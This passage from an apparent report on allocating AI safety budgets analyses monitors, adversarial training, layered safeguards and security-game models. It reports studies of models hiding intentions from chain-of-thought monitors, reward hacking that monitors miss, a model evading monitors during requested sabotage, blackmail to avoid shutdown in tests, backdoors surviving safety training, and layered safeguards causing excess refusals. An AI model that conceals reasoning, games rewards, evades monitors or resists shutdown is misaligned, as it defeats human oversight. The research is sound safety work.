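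Full investigations cost much more than routine reviews. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, used AI to study about 1,300 transcripts from the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR spent roughly $400,000 on the AI models, or about $300 per transcript. Most cases should cost less, because many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens and the team also had message-board files to analyze. At $300 each, investigating 50 cases a week would cost $15,000, and investigating 100,000 would cost $30 million.

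A developer also has to pay people to check that its monitors are running. The risk report summary describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors ran without blocking classifiers for biology. This traffic involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Regularly sending the system a harmless example it should block would have cost very little and could have exposed the problem months earlier.

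### Why the overheads aren't comparable

The published percentages have different denominators, and the monitors do different jobs.

| Monitor | Published figure | Share of what | What it looks for | What an alarm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | The guarded model's inference | Weapons information | Blocks the exchange |
| Anthropic's classifiers, January 2026 | 3.5% | The last-generation classifiers' compute | Weapons information | Blocks the exchange |
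| OpenAI's agent monitor, August 2026 | About 20% | The inference being monitored | Misconduct by agents | Alerts staff, who may pause the activity |

Even when overhead is always measured as a percentage of the guarded model's compute, a low figure may only mean that the model is large. A classifier that needs one unit of compute per token has an overhead of 25% on a model that needs four units, and 5% on a model that needs 20. The classifier uses the same amount of compute in both cases and may give the same protection.

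Coverage can also distort the comparison. If a developer runs a monitor with a 20% compute overhead on a tenth of its inference, the monitor adds 2% to its total inference compute. The developer could report either figure. A monitor with a lower overhead may also be missing more of what it is meant to catch.

A developer could estimate the marginal return of its own monitor by raising the detector's pass rate for a week and counting the serious cases that the extra checks find. If they find none, the next unit of budget may do more good on another measure, though a week of data is weak evidence about very rare events.

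### When a one-off defense is cheaper

If a training defense with a one-off cost of T gives the same protection as a monitor with overhead h, the training defense is cheaper when

U > T/h

where U is the cost of all the inference the model will do in its lifetime. For an invented defense that costs $2 million, the break-even point depends heavily on the monitor.

| Monitor | Overhead | Lifetime inference at which the one-off defense breaks even |
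|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 23.7% | $8.4 million |
| Invented three-stage monitor | 3.1% | $65 million |
| Anthropic's January 2026 system | About 0.83% | $240 million |

For a model with $100 million of lifetime inference, the one-off defense costs less than the 2025 classifiers or the three-stage monitor, but more than twice as much as the January 2026 system. If the developer replaces its model twice as often, each model does half as much inference, and the developer may have to pay for the defense again each time. A monitor also has one-off costs, such as generating examples and training the classifier. If these total M, the break-even point falls to (T − M)/h.

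For biological weapons, published figures allow a rough comparison of the compute used by data filtering and by classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive data filter used 0.83% of training compute, the same percentage as the estimated inference overhead of the January 2026 classifiers. Filtering would then use less compute for any model whose lifetime inference takes more compute than its training. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. The classifiers can block such an exchange, and they also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

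Unequal protection can matter more than cost. Suppose each dollar of inference would cause g dollars of expected harm without a defense, and that the one-off defense prevents 60% of this harm while the monitor prevents 90%. The one-off defense is then better only if

(h − 0.3g) × U > T

With an overhead of 3.1%, the left side is zero or negative once g reaches about 10 cents. Beyond that point the monitor is better at any level of use, because the extra harm it prevents is worth more than its compute costs. This calculation treats a dollar of harm as equal to a dollar of budget. A developer whose last dollar of safety spending prevents more than a dollar of harm should require the monitor to prevent more harm per dollar as well.

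One-off defenses can also have drawbacks that recur as the model is used. Adversarial training in AdvGame, for example, made the Llama model refuse many more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Each time this happens, a customer doesn't get the help they asked for, and a developer that compares defenses only by compute will overlook that loss.

The break-even calculation applies mainly to users' attacks and planted instructions, where both training and monitoring can help.

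Uncertainty about future use favors starting with the monitor. Suppose a model's lifetime inference is equally likely to cost $20 million or $120 million. The three-stage monitor would then cost an average of $2.17 million, slightly more than the $2 million one-off defense. But the developer could run the monitor for the first quarter of the model's life and switch to the one-off defense only if use turned out to be high. This would cost $0.62 million with low use and $2.93 million with high use, an average of about $1.8 million. The developer can delay adversarial training in this way because it can be added after release, but it has to decide on data filtering before pretraining begins.

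## How the measures support, duplicate or undermine one another

Most developers use several measures at once, so the return on each depends on how much they have already spent on the others. The break-even calculation for monitoring left out this dependence because it treated a training defense and a monitor as alternatives.

### Complements, substitutes, weakest links and conflicts

Two measures are complements if spending on one raises the marginal return on the other. For example, red-teaming is worth more when the developer can afford to train against the attacks it finds, and adversarial data is worth more when red-teaming finds new attacks to include in it.

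Two measures are substitutes if spending on one lowers the marginal return of the other. Suppose adversarial training halves the success rate of users' attacks, so that it stops 500 of 1,000 attacks that would otherwise succeed. If a monitor already blocks 90% of those attacks, only 100 are left, and the training still halves the success rate but stops only 50. If R is the residual risk and x_i is the spending on measure i, measures i and j are substitutes when ∂²R/∂x_i∂x_j is positive and complements when it is negative.

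In a weakest-link case, a defense is only as strong as its weakest part. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described this rule for goods that a community provides together, and contrasted it with a "best-shot" rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied both rules to computer systems, along with a "total effort" rule, under which contributions add up. The strength of a city wall, for example, may depend on the height of its lowest point (weakest link) or on the builders' combined work (total effort).

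A developer that controls the whole budget should follow what Varian calls the social optimum. When the result depends on total effort, only the cheapest contributor should do any work. When it depends on the weakest link, all contributors should make the same effort, because any effort above the minimum is wasted.

Tamper resistance depends on the easiest route left open to an attacker. Data filtering doesn't stop an attacker from putting dangerous information in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, which also made filtered models more resistant to attacks on their internal activity. If attackers can choose freely between two routes, the developer should make both equally hard, which may take unequal spending. Suppose delaying an attacker by an extra day costs 1 unit on one route and 2 on the other. A budget of 30 units then buys ten days on each, for 10 and 20 units.

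Two measures conflict if spending on one makes the other less effective. For example, a developer that trains a model against a monitor may teach the model to hide misconduct. The monitor then misses a larger share of the misconduct that remains.

### Do layers multiply?

Developers usually justify layering safeguards by multiplying their failure rates, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

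A common-cause failure is one weakness that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a language missing from all their training data. Suppose a common cause defeats all three safeguards in 5% of attacks, while each still misses 10% overall. Each must then miss 5.26% of the other attacks, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 = 0.10. The share that gets past all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ = 0.0501

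or about 5%, which is 50 times the figure for independent safeguards.

| Number of safeguards | Attacks getting through if misses are independent | Attacks getting through with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

With the common cause, a fourth safeguard of the same kind stops only about 0.013% of attacks. A different kind of safeguard that the common cause doesn't affect would stop about 190 times as many, lowering the share that gets through from 5% to 2.5%, even if it caught only half of the attacks that reached it. If all the misses were independent, the safeguard of the same kind would be the better purchase because it is more accurate. It would stop 0.09% of attacks, compared with 0.05% for the different one.

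The developer can't learn whether the misses share a common cause by testing each safeguard separately, because each one misses 10% of attacks either way. It has to run the same attacks against all three, which is a cheap test to do before deciding whether to buy another layer. With 100 randomly chosen attacks, it would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one get through all three if there is a common cause, and less than a 10% chance if the misses are independent.

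Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favor a technique that fails under different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. One of these ways of failing is a developer's unwillingness or inability to bear the cost of safety. A cut to the safety budget could therefore weaken all five measures at once.

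### Evidence on shared failures

For two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that both miss as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Multiplication is correct only when ρ is zero. In the invented example, any two of the safeguards have a correlation of about 0.47.

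Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model, adapted an attack to each, and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. Different safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but no pair had a correlation clearly above the 0.62 between two runs of the attack on the unprotected model. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so a high correlation doesn't prove that two safeguards share a weakness. It does mean that a developer can't multiply their miss rates to estimate how often both will fail.

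The seven safeguards also differed widely in effectiveness. The attack succeeded 74% of the time without protection and 3% of the time against a separate classifier that judged prompts and answers. Another safeguard, which queries the model with several altered copies of the prompt, lowered the rate to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. Even the classifier's performance depended on the type of attack, since a second type got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

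When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the safeguards, more attacks got through than expected from the separate measurements, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The combined system also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%. A developer that buys seven layers may get little more protection than the best one provides, while its customers face mistaken refusals from all seven.

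Using several models as monitors has similar limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A monitor that raises an alarm when any one of its models objects could catch some problems that a majority vote would miss, but it would also pass on every model's false alarms.

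Buying models from different companies may help somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding that combining models made their failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half of what independence would predict. It also warns that companies train on overlapping public data. Human checkers aren't independent either. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, showed that adding staff to check the same operation can make it less reliable, because each person may leave the work to the others.

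### Training can blind a monitor

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective at catching misbehavior than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If a developer penalizes a model during training whenever the monitor finds a bad intention in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer writing the intention down. It gets the same reward as if it had dropped the intention.

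*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites several studies in which this kind of pressure made reasoning harder to monitor, including one by Baker and colleagues from 2025. OpenAI has also shown that this can happen, and its policy is not to grade written reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it has done so by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders saw the reasoning of several models that OpenAI later released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability.

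Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI but explains what OpenAI's evidence could have missed. The grader that saw the reasoning scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those and lost reward each time, it might have learned to stop mentioning it without changing OpenAI's overall monitorability score. The reviewer estimated a chance of around 3% that the models had learned to suppress such thoughts.

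Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that later models could inherit the problem if developers train them on the reasoning of affected models. OpenAI found its own accidents with a new automated system. Running such a check before training is probably much cheaper than investigating several models after their release.

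A flawed reward can also teach a model to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning, even if no grader sees that reasoning. Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models from the same starting point. They rewarded one model in each pair for doing the task properly and the other for something else, such as exceeding the word limit in the prompt or writing code that passed only some of the tests. The models with flawed rewards cheated 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others, and a monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating. Some answers were three times the word limit, although the reasoning was mainly about staying within it.

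Spending more on a chain-of-thought monitor doesn't help it detect reasoning that the model didn't write down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes this monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, and recommends looking for the earliest one that has failed. Yan and Hewitt changed the training instead. They had another model infer what the reward really favored and added that description to the prompts, which raised monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The time engineers spend checking and describing rewards can therefore raise the return on monitoring.

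Monitoring may lose value even if developers avoid all these mistakes. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reports that OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, is gradually becoming less able to rely on written reasoning, and gives three causes:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
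- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) shows the trend in GPT-6 Astra. Astra resisted jailbreaks and planted instructions much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. But it was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI had found surprisingly little such control in earlier tests and called that good news for monitoring. When testers asked Astra to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors.

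OpenAI hasn't shown that the robustness training caused the loss of monitorability, and its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. But if the flags in the simulation depended partly on written reasoning, some of the improvement could have come from Astra leaving things out of that reasoning.

A developer should subtract such losses from the benefit of training. Suppose a model would commit 100 acts of misconduct and the monitor catches 80 in time to prevent harm. A new training method halves the misconduct to 50 acts, but the monitor now catches only half of those. Missed acts rise from 20 to 25, while alarms fall from 80 to 25. Managers who looked only at the alarms would think the problem had shrunk by more than two thirds. The training reduces harm only if the monitor still catches more than 60% of the remaining 50 acts.

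To make this calculation, the developer needs to measure how well the monitor works before and after training. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides tests and code that the developer could use. Evaluations and monitoring are complements in this case.

### Training can use up a test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a conflict between training and evaluation at Anthropic. Their test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this lowered misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much such data lowered it to about 1%.

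The direct approach didn't reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Anthropic used it to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The training made the test less useful for detecting misconduct without fixing much of the underlying problem.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried a different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. With 3 million tokens of it, they matched the test result they had got from about 85 million tokens of direct training, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. The smaller dataset was therefore a better use of compute and preserved more of the test's value.

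Testing the model on a few held-back examples of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the model had learned to handle that kind of dilemma. Developers also need tests that look quite different from the training data. If training makes a test useless, developers should count the cost of replacing it as part of the cost of the training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies which alignment tests the company built after training, and warns that finding no failures doesn't prove a model reliable across settings.

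Kutasov and colleagues still think that training directly on a narrow problem, such as one jailbreak, is sensible. Such training becomes dangerous when a developer treats a symptom of a broad problem as the whole problem.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behavior could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they misbehaved less often in tests but kept the backdoor. The models are now old and the researchers planted the behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. It does show that a model's failure rate can fall while the model becomes more deceptive.

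### Resistance to one attack can cost resistance to another

Two kinds of adversarial data can also conflict. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied image classifiers and proved that, in a simple setting, there must be a trade-off between robustness to two kinds of attack. A classifier in this setting can rely on one strong clue or on many weak ones. A large change to the strong clue defeats the first strategy, and tiny changes to every clue defeat the second. No classifier in this setting does better than chance when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks.

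The trade-off was milder with real images. Training against several types of disturbance usually added 5–10% to the error rate, compared with training against each one alone. The loss was much larger for models trained to recognize handwritten digits despite three types of disturbance, which got only about half the digits right under attack. This was partly because training had disrupted the signals some attacks use to search for weaknesses, which made the models look more robust than they were.

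Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin looked for similar effects in language models that score texts (*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, 2026). The table shows their results for rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. In one attack, they made small spelling and word changes to an irrelevant passage until it ranked first. In the other, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and checked whether the passage's score rose.

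| Training | Average number of edit steps needed | Inserted sentences that raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 122 | 21.1% |
| Against edits | 270 | 23.0% |
| Against insertions | 112 | 0.20% |
| Several methods combined | 273 | 0.32% |

Training against either attack alone made the reranker slightly worse against the other. Training against both gave nearly all the benefit of each and slightly improved its ordinary ranking. Tamber and colleagues chose one of three types of altered text at random for each passage, so covering more attacks needn't multiply the compute. Training against a single attack still worked better in some comparisons, and most of the edit attacks eventually succeeded whatever the training.

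There are signs that language models, like other models, can become more vulnerable to one type of attack when trained to resist another. The safety training that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested made attacks with rewritten prompts harder but gradient-based attacks more successful. Astra, however, improved against both jailbreaks and planted instructions. The evidence since 2025 therefore supports testing for trade-offs, but it doesn't show that language models face the strict trade-off in Tramèr and Boneh's proof. A developer should spread its adversarial data over several types of attack and test each type separately.

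### One finding can serve several measures

The links between measures can also save money. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing on Astra to check that they no longer worked. It also uses monitoring to find behavior that alignment training should correct. Kutasov and colleagues began their work because an assessment of Claude 4 during training had revealed problems, which led Anthropic to improve its safety training.

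Evaluations help engineers decide how sensitive to make a monitor's detector by measuring how many attacks it would miss at each setting. The idea that makes staged monitors cheap can also reduce the cost of evaluations. OpenAI describes a method called LASER, which uses simple classifiers together with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

Separate team budgets can prevent a developer from using these links. Suppose a red-team finding costs 5 units and is worth 3 to the team that trains the model, 2 to the team that runs evaluations and 2 to the team that runs the monitor. The finding is worth 7 in total, but no single team would pay for it. This is the free-rider problem that Varian analyzed. One person with authority over the whole safety budget could buy the finding.

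### What this means for fixed shares

Giving each measure a fixed share of the budget is easy to plan and defend, and it works for complementary measures that the developer uses in constant proportions. In the earlier red-teaming example, each failure cost 5 units to find and 15 to fix, so a quarter of the money should go to finding failures whether the budget is 20 or 2,000.

Fixed shares work badly for substitutes. Suppose users' attacks would cause 100 units of harm. After the developer spends y on monitoring and x on adversarial training, the remaining harm is

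100 × (0.05 + 0.95·exp(−0.1y)) × (0.3 + 0.7·exp(−0.05x))

Monitoring misses at least 5% of cases and training at least 30%, however much the developer spends on them. The formula assumes that the two measures' misses are independent.

| Budget | Best share for monitoring | Best share for training | Harm left | Harm left with the other budget's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 91% | 9% | 6.6 | 9.4 |
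| 100 | 53% | 47% | 2.0 | 3.7 |

With a small budget, nearly all the money should go to monitoring because it reduces harm faster than training does. With a larger budget, training should get a larger share, because monitoring is close to its limit and training covers part of monitoring's blind spot. A developer that kept the small budget's shares as its budget grew would be left with 86% more harm than necessary. If neither measure had a blind spot, all the money should go to monitoring at any budget, as in Varian's total-effort case.

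In a weakest-link case, the route that costs more to defend needs a larger share of the budget. If engineers halve the cost of defending one route, its share should fall so that more can be spent on the other. In the earlier example of two attack routes, halving the cost of defending the more expensive one would change the best split of 30 units from 10 and 20 to 15 and 15, and would increase the delay on each route from 10 days to 15.

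When measures conflict, the developer should set a condition on spending, however it divides the budget. In the example with 100 acts of misconduct, the developer would fund the new training method only if tests showed that the monitor still caught more than 60% of the remaining misconduct.

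## Dividing the budget when threats are uncertain and attackers adapt

The equal-return rule requires estimates that a developer often doesn't have. The developer has to guess how well each measure will work and which threats will matter, and attackers may change their plans once they see the defenses. A common response is to spread the money across measures, as an investor does by buying many stocks.

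In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), Krakovna argued that research teams should start from different assumptions about future AI systems, so that at least some of the assumptions are more likely to be right. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a "portfolio approach" to uncertainty about how hard AI safety is. The company wanted research that would help most if safety proved difficult but solvable, and that would also provide a warning if it proved impossible.

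### The portfolio argument

If nobody knows in advance which measures will work, and the measures won't all fail together, a developer that spreads its budget across several measures should be less likely to end up with very little protection.

Suppose two measures each have a 50% chance of working. A measure that works prevents 60 units of harm if it gets the whole budget and 30 if it gets half.

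| | All on one measure | Half on each, independent | Half on each, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chance of preventing nothing | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of preventing all 60 | 50% | 25% | 40% |

Harry Markowitz's 1952 model of investment uses the same idea. It measures risk by the variance of the return, which is larger when the return is likely to land far from its average. If a share w of the money goes to one asset and the rest to another, then

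variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two returns and ρ is their correlation. The investor looks for the mix with the lowest variance at each level of expected return. A lower correlation makes the last term smaller, so spreading the money removes more of the risk.

One objection is that a developer shouldn't care about variance. Investors accept a lower average return in exchange for less variance, but a developer that wants to minimize expected harm has no reason to, and the expected harm prevented is 30 in every column of the table. On this view, diminishing returns are the only reason to spread the budget, and the equal-return rule already accounts for them.

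Variance does matter if avoiding disaster requires preventing some minimum amount of harm. Splitting the budget is then safer only when partial success is enough to reach that minimum. If the minimum is 20 units, splitting the money between two independent measures cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%, because either one is enough. If the minimum is 50 units, both measures must work, so splitting raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

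It can also be worth funding a weaker option if it might otherwise shut down and could later become the better one, as a commenter on the forum post *Uncorrelated bets* points out. For example, a developer that disbands a specialist red team may need a long time to rebuild it.

### Where the analogy fails

Investors can estimate variances and correlations from years of prices, but a developer has only a few test results for its safety measures, often from older models and in different units.

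Dividing the budget lowers the chance of preventing nothing, but in the example, a correlation of 0.6 removes 60% of that reduction. Dung and Mai raise the same problem for layered safeguards.

The most important difference from investing is that spending on safety changes its own returns, whereas a small investor who buys a stock doesn't make the company less profitable. Training a model against its monitor can make the monitor worse, and defending one route well gives attackers a reason to use another. Markowitz's model doesn't account for an opponent, so a developer can follow its advice to look at correlations but can't use it to calculate how to split the budget.

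### Four rules for choosing a split

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing under uncertainty. In this invented example, one of three threats will turn out to be the main one. The table shows the harm that remains if the developer spends its whole budget on a single measure. With no protection, the harm would be 60 from users' attacks, 100 from the model's own misconduct and 40 from stolen weights.

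| Whole budget spent on | Users' attacks (70% likely) | Model's own misconduct (20%) | Stolen weights (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial data | 10 | 95 | 40 |
| Monitoring | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Tamper resistance | 60 | 100 | 15 |

For simplicity, we assume that half the money gives half the reduction in harm. The regret of a choice under a given threat is the harm it leaves minus the harm the best choice for that threat would have left.

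| Rule | Adversarial data / monitoring / tamper resistance | Expected harm | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected result | 100% / 0% / 0% | 30 | 95 | 55 |
| Best worst case | 0% / 100% / 0% | 33 | 40 | 25 |
| Least regret | 20% / 64% / 16% | 37 | 61 | 21 |
| Equal shares | 33% / 33% / 33% | 42 | 78 | 38 |

Choosing the best expected result assumes that the developer can trust its probabilities, and here a small error could change the choice. If the chance of misconduct were 24% instead of 20%, and the chance of users' attacks 66%, adversarial data and monitoring would be equally good. If misconduct were slightly more likely than that, the developer would spend the whole budget on monitoring. Diminishing returns would make the shift more gradual, but few developers could defend a choice that depends on the difference between 20% and 24%.

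The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, and in this example it reduces the worst case from 95 to 40 while adding only 3 units of expected harm. It works poorly when the worst case is very unlikely. If the chance of misconduct were one in a thousand and the chance of users' attacks 89.9%, the rule would still put the whole budget into monitoring, for an expected harm of 31, compared with 13 for adversarial data. The rule also gives whoever writes the list of threats a lot of influence, because adding one frightening scenario can redirect the whole budget.

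The least-regret rule also ignores probabilities, but it ranks options by how much better the developer could have done. Compared with spending everything on monitoring, following it lowers the harm from stolen weights by 4 and raises the harm from misconduct by 21. That is a poor trade for anyone who cares more about reducing harm than about avoiding regret. The rule is most useful for finding a compromise when managers disagree about the probabilities and no option is tolerable in every case.

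An equal split requires no estimates, so a confident but wrong estimate can't ruin it. In this example, it does worse than funding monitoring alone on every metric in the table. It also depends on how the developer lists its measures. If the developer counted classifiers and agent monitors separately, monitoring would get half the budget instead of a third.

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a US formula for terrorism-preparedness grants that divided 40% of the money equally among the states, whatever their size or risk. An official from a rural county in Washington State complained that the county had received equipment it wouldn't use, when the real threat was in Seattle.

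### When an attacker picks the route

None of the four rules allows for an attacker who sees how the budget is split before choosing what to do. Researchers study that problem with security games, in which a defender has too few resources to cover every target and an attacker chooses where to strike. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits first and the attacker responds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems in use that apply this model. One scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and the other assigned air marshals to flights.

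*Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) showed that a defender who has to divide its resources before the attacker strikes does best by minimizing the attacker's largest expected gain. This changes the split in the three-route example. Suppose the loss remaining on each route equals the attacker's expected gain there, and the attacker uses only the route with the largest expected gain.

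| Route | Split with the lowest total loss | Loss left | Split with the lowest largest gain | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8 | 3.7 | 56 | 6.1 |
| Second | 30.7 | 1.9 | 19 | 6.1 |
| Third | 3.5 | 9.3 | 25 | 6.1 |
| Total loss if all three are attacked | | 14.9 | | 18.2 |
| Loss if the attacker picks one | | 9.3 | | 6.1 |

Under the earlier split, the attacker would choose the third route and gain 9.3. Under the new split, the attacker can gain only about 6.1 on any route, roughly a third less. Always funding the route with the largest remaining risk is the right policy against this attacker, although it was a mistake when the aim was to lower the total risk.

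The third route's share rises from 3.5 to 25 because each unit removes only about 2% of the remaining loss there, so cutting that loss from 9.3 to 6.1 takes more than 21 units. Under the earlier rule, those units did more good on the other two routes. Now they would achieve nothing on those routes, because the attacker has already stopped considering them. Once the losses on all three routes are equal, five eighths of any extra money should go to the third route, a quarter to the first and an eighth to the second, to keep the losses equal.

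To find the split, the developer spends on the route where the attacker gains most until that gain falls to the level of the next largest, then lowers both together, and so on. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) uses a similar procedure, covering each target until the attacker's gain falls to a common level or the resources run out. In the three-route example, the first 18 units go to the first route, and the next 42 are split between the first and second. The third route gets a share only when the budget exceeds about 60.

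The method also shows when further spending on a route stops helping. If no available measure could lower the third route's loss of 10, the developer would need only 60 units to bring the other two down to the same level. Spending the remaining 40 on those two wouldn't lower the attacker's best gain. An open developer with no effective tamper resistance could be in this position, and it might do better to spend the 40 on research into defenses for the third route.

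### What the attacker wants

Leveling the losses works only if attackers most want to cause the harms the developer most fears. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which an attacker values three targets equally, but the defender benefits more from catching the attacker at some than at others. With one patrol, the defender minimizes the attacker's gain by covering each target a third of the time, but its own best guaranteed result comes from covering them 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time. An AI developer's priorities can differ from its attackers' in the same way. For example, a scammer who plants instructions in emails wants money and may have no interest in the attack route that could cause the most deaths.

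Bier's model assumes that the defender doesn't know the attacker's preferences, but the attacker can see the defenses. Protecting one target then makes attacks on the others more likely, so protecting it too heavily can leave the defender worse off. If attackers could switch from a harmless nuisance to something deadly, the developer may be better off leaving the nuisance fairly easy to carry out. Leaving a low-value target undefended can also be the best choice, especially when the budget is small. In the model, the defender does better when its allocation is public, because defenses can only steer an attacker who sees them.

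Payment fraud shows attackers moving in this way. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) recounts that when UK banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases without a card present rose sharply. The banks had expected some of the drop in shop fraud, but not how quickly criminals would adapt.

A defense can also push attackers toward rarer and more damaging attacks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) accounts for this deflection when dividing a fixed budget between detecting attacks and preventing them. In its model, the best detection budget is zero once attackers are capable enough, and stronger deflection lowers the level of capability at which this happens. The result depends on how the model represents deflection, so it doesn't justify ending the monitoring of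 AI systems, but it is a reason to check what attackers do after a new monitor starts blocking them.

### Making an attack unprofitable

A developer may be able to deter an attacker without closing every route. In Majumdar and Chavan's *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender and an attacker race to find the same flaw. The defender pays for testing, which helps it find the flaw first, and for incident response, which shortens the time an attacker can use it. The attacker gives up when

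average time to find × average time to repair ≤ c / (v × r)

where c is the cost of a unit of the attacker's effort, v is the value of the flaw to the attacker per day, and r is the rate at which a unit of effort finds it. Suppose a unit of effort costs $1,000 and has roughly a 1% chance per day of finding the flaw, which is worth $1,000 a day. The right side is then 100. A developer that takes 50 days to find such flaws deters the attacker if it can repair them within two days of a breach. If repairs take ten days, it has to find flaws within ten.

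Automated testing and human red-teaming are substitutes in this model, so the defender should buy whichever finds flaws more cheaply. But testing and incident response affect different parts of the attacker's profit, and the best plan may fund either, both or neither. Deterrence can also cost more than the harm it would prevent. Majumdar and Chavan find that, if the speed of repair is fixed, the defender should buy full deterrence only if testing is cheap enough and otherwise accept some attacks.

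In the model, harm grows with the time a flaw stays open. That assumption is reasonable for fraud, but a single answer that helps someone build a biological weapon does its damage at once, so fast repair can't replace prevention in that case.

### Holding money back

A developer that expects surprises can keep part of its budget in reserve. Böhme and Moore modeled a defender facing 25 threats. The defender can only estimate how much each threat would cost the attacker, who always uses the cheapest one. The defender either buys all its protection at the start or adds more after seeing which attacks occur.

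| | Moderate uncertainty, all at the start | Moderate uncertainty, staged | High uncertainty, all at the start | High uncertainty, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses bought at the start | 12 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Rounds with an attack | 2.4% | 6.1% | 100% | 15.7% |
| Return on security spending | 31% | 53% | None | 35% |

With moderate uncertainty, the defender that waits suffers more attacks but wastes less money than the one that has to decide everything at the start. The waiting defender can afford to learn from attacks because each one costs only 2.5% of the asset's value. With high uncertainty, the defender that has to decide everything at the start buys no protection.

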